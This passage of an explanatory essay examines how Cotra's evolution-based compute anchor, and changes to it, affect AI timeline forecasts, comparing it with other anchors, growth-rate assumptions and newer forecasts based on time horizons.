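Qiu, Gan and colleagues nevertheless used the method in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters. They describe this as the first success at that scale without reducing the number of dimensions, and they present the method as a serious alternative to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn rewards.

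Their result does not show that evolution can match gradient descent from the start. Fine-tuning adjusts a model that has already learned language by gradient descent, and by then relatively few directions of change in its weights may matter. Reinforcement learning is also easier for evolution to match than next-token prediction, where gradient descent has its greatest advantage because every token has a correct target. Reinforcement learning often provides only one score for a whole answer, and as with evolution, that score doesn't identify which steps helped.

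Evolution strategies may be most useful when the goal is difficult to split into separate examples. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* trains a model to judge correctly whether it knows an answer. The score depends on how the model's answer relates to its statement about its own knowledge. An evolutionary method can score the model's behaviour as a whole, so it suits this goal better than ordinary gradient training, which works on individual examples.

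### Whether evolution's total can limit other methods

A more basic objection is that the amount of computation evolution used is no guide to how much a different method would need. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, compares computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computer chips use energy too differently. Yudkowsky argues that they will use computation just as differently, and that the mistake of comparing them is harder to notice in this case only because nobody understands how either a brain or a future AGI turns computation into thought.

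The usual reply is that evolution's total compute can still serve as an upper bound. Alexander, for example, doubts that human intelligence required the evolution of Australia's marsupials, and considers the total relevant only as an extreme upper limit. If engineers have a better method than natural selection, they will need less than 1e41 FLOP, and the bound holds even if nobody can say how much less.

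Yudkowsky's energy example shows that a biological figure is not always an upper bound on what AI would need. The brain uses 20 watts, while data centres use millions. Evolution's computation is a more plausible upper bound because engineers could, in principle, simulate the process. They would still need a suitable environment and set of possible designs, as well as any luck that Earth had.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, adds the condition that evolution could not discover kinds of algorithm that people cannot. If so, people will match biology once they have the same amount of computation, or sooner if biology doesn't use the best algorithm. Otherwise, researchers might have more than 1e41 FLOP and still fail because they were searching in the wrong place.

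Another commenter, adamShimi, accepts the upper bound but argues that it applies to the whole human search, including the research that leads to a successful design. Counting that research adds little, since eight billion people thinking about AI for a century would perform about 2.5e34 FLOP of brain computation, less than a millionth of evolution's total. The harder problem is that nobody can say in advance whether their thinking would lead to the right idea.

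Yudkowsky does not believe that enough computation guarantees success. In 2021 he expected that GPT-3's design, scaled up and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Later language models have gone much further, but their developers also changed the training, so this is not a clean test of his prediction. His doubt concerned a particular engineering method and does not affect the fact that natural selection produced intelligence at least once.

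When he does compare AI training with biology, he places it between evolution, which he regards as blind chance eventually finding something good, and a human childhood, when an intelligent brain learns as much as it can from experience. He expects new methods to move AI closer to childhood. On Cotra's figures, evolution corresponds to 1e41 FLOP and a childhood to 1e24, seventeen orders of magnitude apart. A method could be a billion times more efficient than evolution and still need 1e32 FLOP, about 200,000 times the training compute of Grok 4.

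## What the reduction does to AGI forecasts

Evolution's 1e41 FLOP is one of six guesses in Cotra's forecast for the compute needed to train transformative AI. It is the largest of the six, and she gives it only 10% weight, so dividing it among several origins of intelligence barely changes her median date. The division matters more to people who use the evolution estimate as an upper bound.

### From a compute requirement to a date

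Cotra first estimates how much compute a developer would need to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She then estimates the chance that a developer could afford the required compute by a given year, and uses this as the probability of transformative AI by that year.

Epoch AI summarises her assumptions about what developers can afford:

- Better algorithms double the efficiency of training every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between hypotheses.
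- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, then levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

Effective compute is the FLOP a developer can buy multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For example, 1e27 FLOP used with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 1e28 FLOP.

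The table lists Cotra's hypotheses. Three of them assume a neural network about ten times the size of a human brain. These three differ in horizon length, which is roughly how much experience is needed to tell whether a change to the network has helped.

| Hypothesis | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
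| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after hours to decades | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

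For the last 10%, Cotra assumed that nobody would develop transformative AI this century. The whole model gives a probability of transformative AI of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

### Why the median hardly moves

The three hypotheses that require the least compute have a combined weight of 35%, and half the weight of the medium-horizon hypothesis brings the total to 50%. The median of the combined distribution is therefore near 3e34 FLOP, about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Moving the anchor affects the median only by changing how much of the anchor's distribution lies below that value.

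A rough calculation shows that the reduction barely changes the forecast. Suppose the evolution anchor is a bell curve centred on 1e41 FLOP, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. About 10% of it lies below 3e34 FLOP, which contributes one percentage point to the overall forecast. Dividing 1e41 by five, to account for five origins of intelligence, lowers the centre by 0.7 orders of magnitude and raises that share to about 12%, which adds roughly a quarter of a point to the forecast. Since the model's probability rises by about two points a year between 2030 and 2050, the median date becomes less than two months earlier.

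Even this small change is generous, because the anchor is supposed to cover human-level intelligence, which has only one known origin.

### The anchor as a ceiling

Some readers care more about the upper end of the model than about its average. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra did her research. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most criticisms of the model's details but used it to judge which dates would be surprising. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three, partly because the model projects that developers will by then be able to afford as much computation as all animals in history performed. He could sympathise with an estimate as low as one in three, but no lower.

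*Forecasting transformative AI* calls the evolution analysis "very conservative", since machine learning improves much faster than natural selection, but says it still gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. It argues that even if human brains reason in ways no current AI can match, a rerun of natural history should rediscover whatever makes them special.

Sempere also found the anchor more persuasive than its 10% weight suggests, because he believed that as much computation as evolution used would probably produce human-level intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt call the anchor a soft upper bound and expect people who doubt that AI will arrive soon to favour values near it. Their own energy-based estimate of about 2e40 FLOP would lower that bound by 0.7 orders of magnitude, the same as dividing it by five origins.

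The next table extends the bell-curve calculation to 2100. It assumes developers can by then afford about 1e41 FLOP in 2020 terms, the amount implied by a 50% chance on the evolution anchor. The saving of 2.5 orders of magnitude comes from counting only the computation in the bird branch. The increase of six orders of magnitude is the top of the range for how lucky Earth may have been.

| Change to the anchor | Shift in the median date | Chance by 2100 if the evolution hypothesis is right | Overall chance by 2100 |
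|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 78% |
| 0.7 orders lower | Under 2 months earlier | 56% | 79% |
| 2.5 orders lower | 7 months earlier | 69% | 80% |
| 6 orders higher | 6 months later | 12% | 74% |

These figures are approximate because Cotra's actual curve is wider and skewed, but they show why two people can reasonably disagree about whether the anchor matters. Anyone using the overall forecast can ignore all three changes, but they matter more to someone who argues that AI cannot need more compute than evolution used. The separate origins of intelligence make that person slightly more confident, but they would lose most of their confidence if Earth was as lucky as the largest correction allows.

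Sempere's suggested update for the missing environment was similarly modest. He thought people should widen their timelines slightly towards later dates and be slightly less confident in arguments that rely on AGI arriving this century. He suggested a change of about 0.1% for someone who tracks a forecast in a spreadsheet and does not particularly care about the evolution anchor, and about 10% for someone who moves the anchor's whole weight to much later dates and strongly favours Cotra's estimate over others.

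### Converting orders of magnitude into years

A saving in compute also has a value in time, because developers who need less of it can start sooner. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, then:

years saved = orders of magnitude saved / log10(yearly growth factor)

In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's forecast, Scott Alexander reports that she and Tom Davidson, a researcher who later extended her model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's measurements and projections put the growth at 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, as summarized by Epoch AI, multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year, perhaps because she expected training runs to increase rapidly up to 2025 and more slowly afterwards.

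| Change in the requirement | At 2.5-fold growth | At 3.6-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 orders lower | 21 months earlier | 15 months earlier | 8 months earlier |
| 2.5 orders lower | 6.3 years earlier | 4.5 years earlier | 2.4 years earlier |
| 6 orders higher | 15 years later | 11 years later | 5.8 years later |

These are changes in the date when developers could afford the compute estimated by the evolution anchor. They are much larger than the shifts in Cotra's median because Cotra gives most of the weight to the other hypotheses.

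None of the growth rates is likely to last until developers can afford 1e41 FLOP. In Cotra's model, the price of computation stops falling after about 20 halvings, or 50 years, and spending eventually grows only as fast as the economy. Better algorithms would then provide most of the remaining growth. If their efficiency doubled every two to three years, a reduction of 0.7 orders of magnitude would make the forecast about five to seven years earlier, and a reduction of 2.5 orders would make it 17 to 25 years earlier. Once algorithms also reached their limit, even a small reduction could make the forecast decades earlier.

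Faster growth has the opposite effect. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, as Epoch AI's figures imply, Grok 4's training compute in 2025 was worth about 1.2e29 FLOP in 2020 terms. The largest training run would then reach 1e41 FLOP in about 2037 if growth is 10.7-fold a year, and in about 2047 if it is 3.6-fold. The 2037 date would require a training run with more than two million times the actual FLOP of Grok 4, so it mainly shows how much the forecast depends on the growth rate.

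The calculation also assumes that the anchor is the compute required with 2020 algorithms. Progress in training language models might do little to speed up a simulation of evolution, which would also need faster ways to simulate an environment. A commenter under Sempere's post notes that Cotra's spreadsheet handles algorithmic progress separately for each anchor. The commenter adds that the speed of progress towards the evolution anchor matters only if AI takes a very long time, because otherwise developers will never come close to using that much compute.

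### How the anchor has fared

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn made several changes to Cotra's model, including cutting the evolution anchor's weight to 3%. In his best guess, he also lowered the genome anchor's weight to 1% and kept 10% for the possibility that AI needs more compute than any anchor implies. His median forecast was 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052.

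The evolution anchor accounts for little of that difference. Under the same rough assumptions, moving seven percentage points of probability from it to the medium-horizon hypothesis would make the median about a year and a half earlier. This shift has a larger effect than dividing 1e41 by five because it moves that probability away from very high compute requirements altogether.

Hobbhahn's other changes matter more. He assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, compared with Cotra's 2 to 3.5. He also made the transformative model about 30 times smaller, at roughly a third of the human brain's computing speed. Under Cotra's rule that training compute changes by about two orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude in model size, this lowers the compute estimates of the neural-network hypotheses by around three orders of magnitude. In separate estimates that reflected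 considerations outside the model, he gave the evolution anchor a 5% weight and reached a median of 2041. By December 2023, his median for AGI had moved to 2030 or earlier.

Cotra shortened her median to 2040 in 2022. According to Alexander, her original forecast erred mainly by underestimating algorithmic progress, which she expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. On a log scale, that underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth.

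Cotra based her estimate mostly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same performance, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but cannot yet test their ideas on a transformative model. She warned that she had spent less time on this assumption than on any other main part of her forecasting model. Later research found that progress looks much slower on easy tasks, such as the one in the 2020 study, than on hard ones.

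The choice of anchors mattered much less. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the one based on a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. Five years of growth at 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold adds 2.4 orders of magnitude to effective compute. That is over three times the reduction from assuming five origins, and about the same as the reduction from counting only the bird branch.

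Davidson's version of the model, which let AI speed up its own development, gave a median forecast of 2043. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it, the date moved to 2030. Alexander considers 2030 close to current opinion, but agreement with other forecasts is weaker evidence than the arrival of AGI would be. The anchors remain mostly untested. In 2020 terms, Grok 4's training compute was about one order of magnitude above the lifetime anchor's median and about two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon median.

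### What current forecasts use instead

Biological estimates still have some influence on forecasting models. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) places Cotra's report in a line of methods that began with comparisons between computers and the brain. It says that Davidson's model and Epoch's GATE, a model of AI's economic effects, set the training requirement for AGI by the same method as Cotra. Both then add the effect of automating AI research, which can shorten the time needed to meet that requirement.

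The AI Futures Project still uses effective compute but estimates progress from time horizons, which the research organisation METR measures. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured in hours of work for a human expert. It differs from Cotra's horizon length, which concerns feedback during training. Time horizons let forecasters extrapolate from what AI systems can already do, without first estimating how much computation evolution or a human childhood required.

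In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The update cites METR's revised measurements as one reason for the change.

Cotra, who now works at METR, also argues from time horizons. In January 2026 she predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest measured horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by then, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter.

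Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours. She kept the chance of full automation in 2026 at about 10% and thought it much more likely within three or five years. Neither post mentions evolution's computation or gives a new median year for transformative AI.

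Forecasts based on time horizons still need a threshold. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself. METR's measured horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, requiring five months instead of one would delay the forecast by about 15 months, the same delay a fivefold increase in the evolution anchor would cause at the growth rate Cotra expected.
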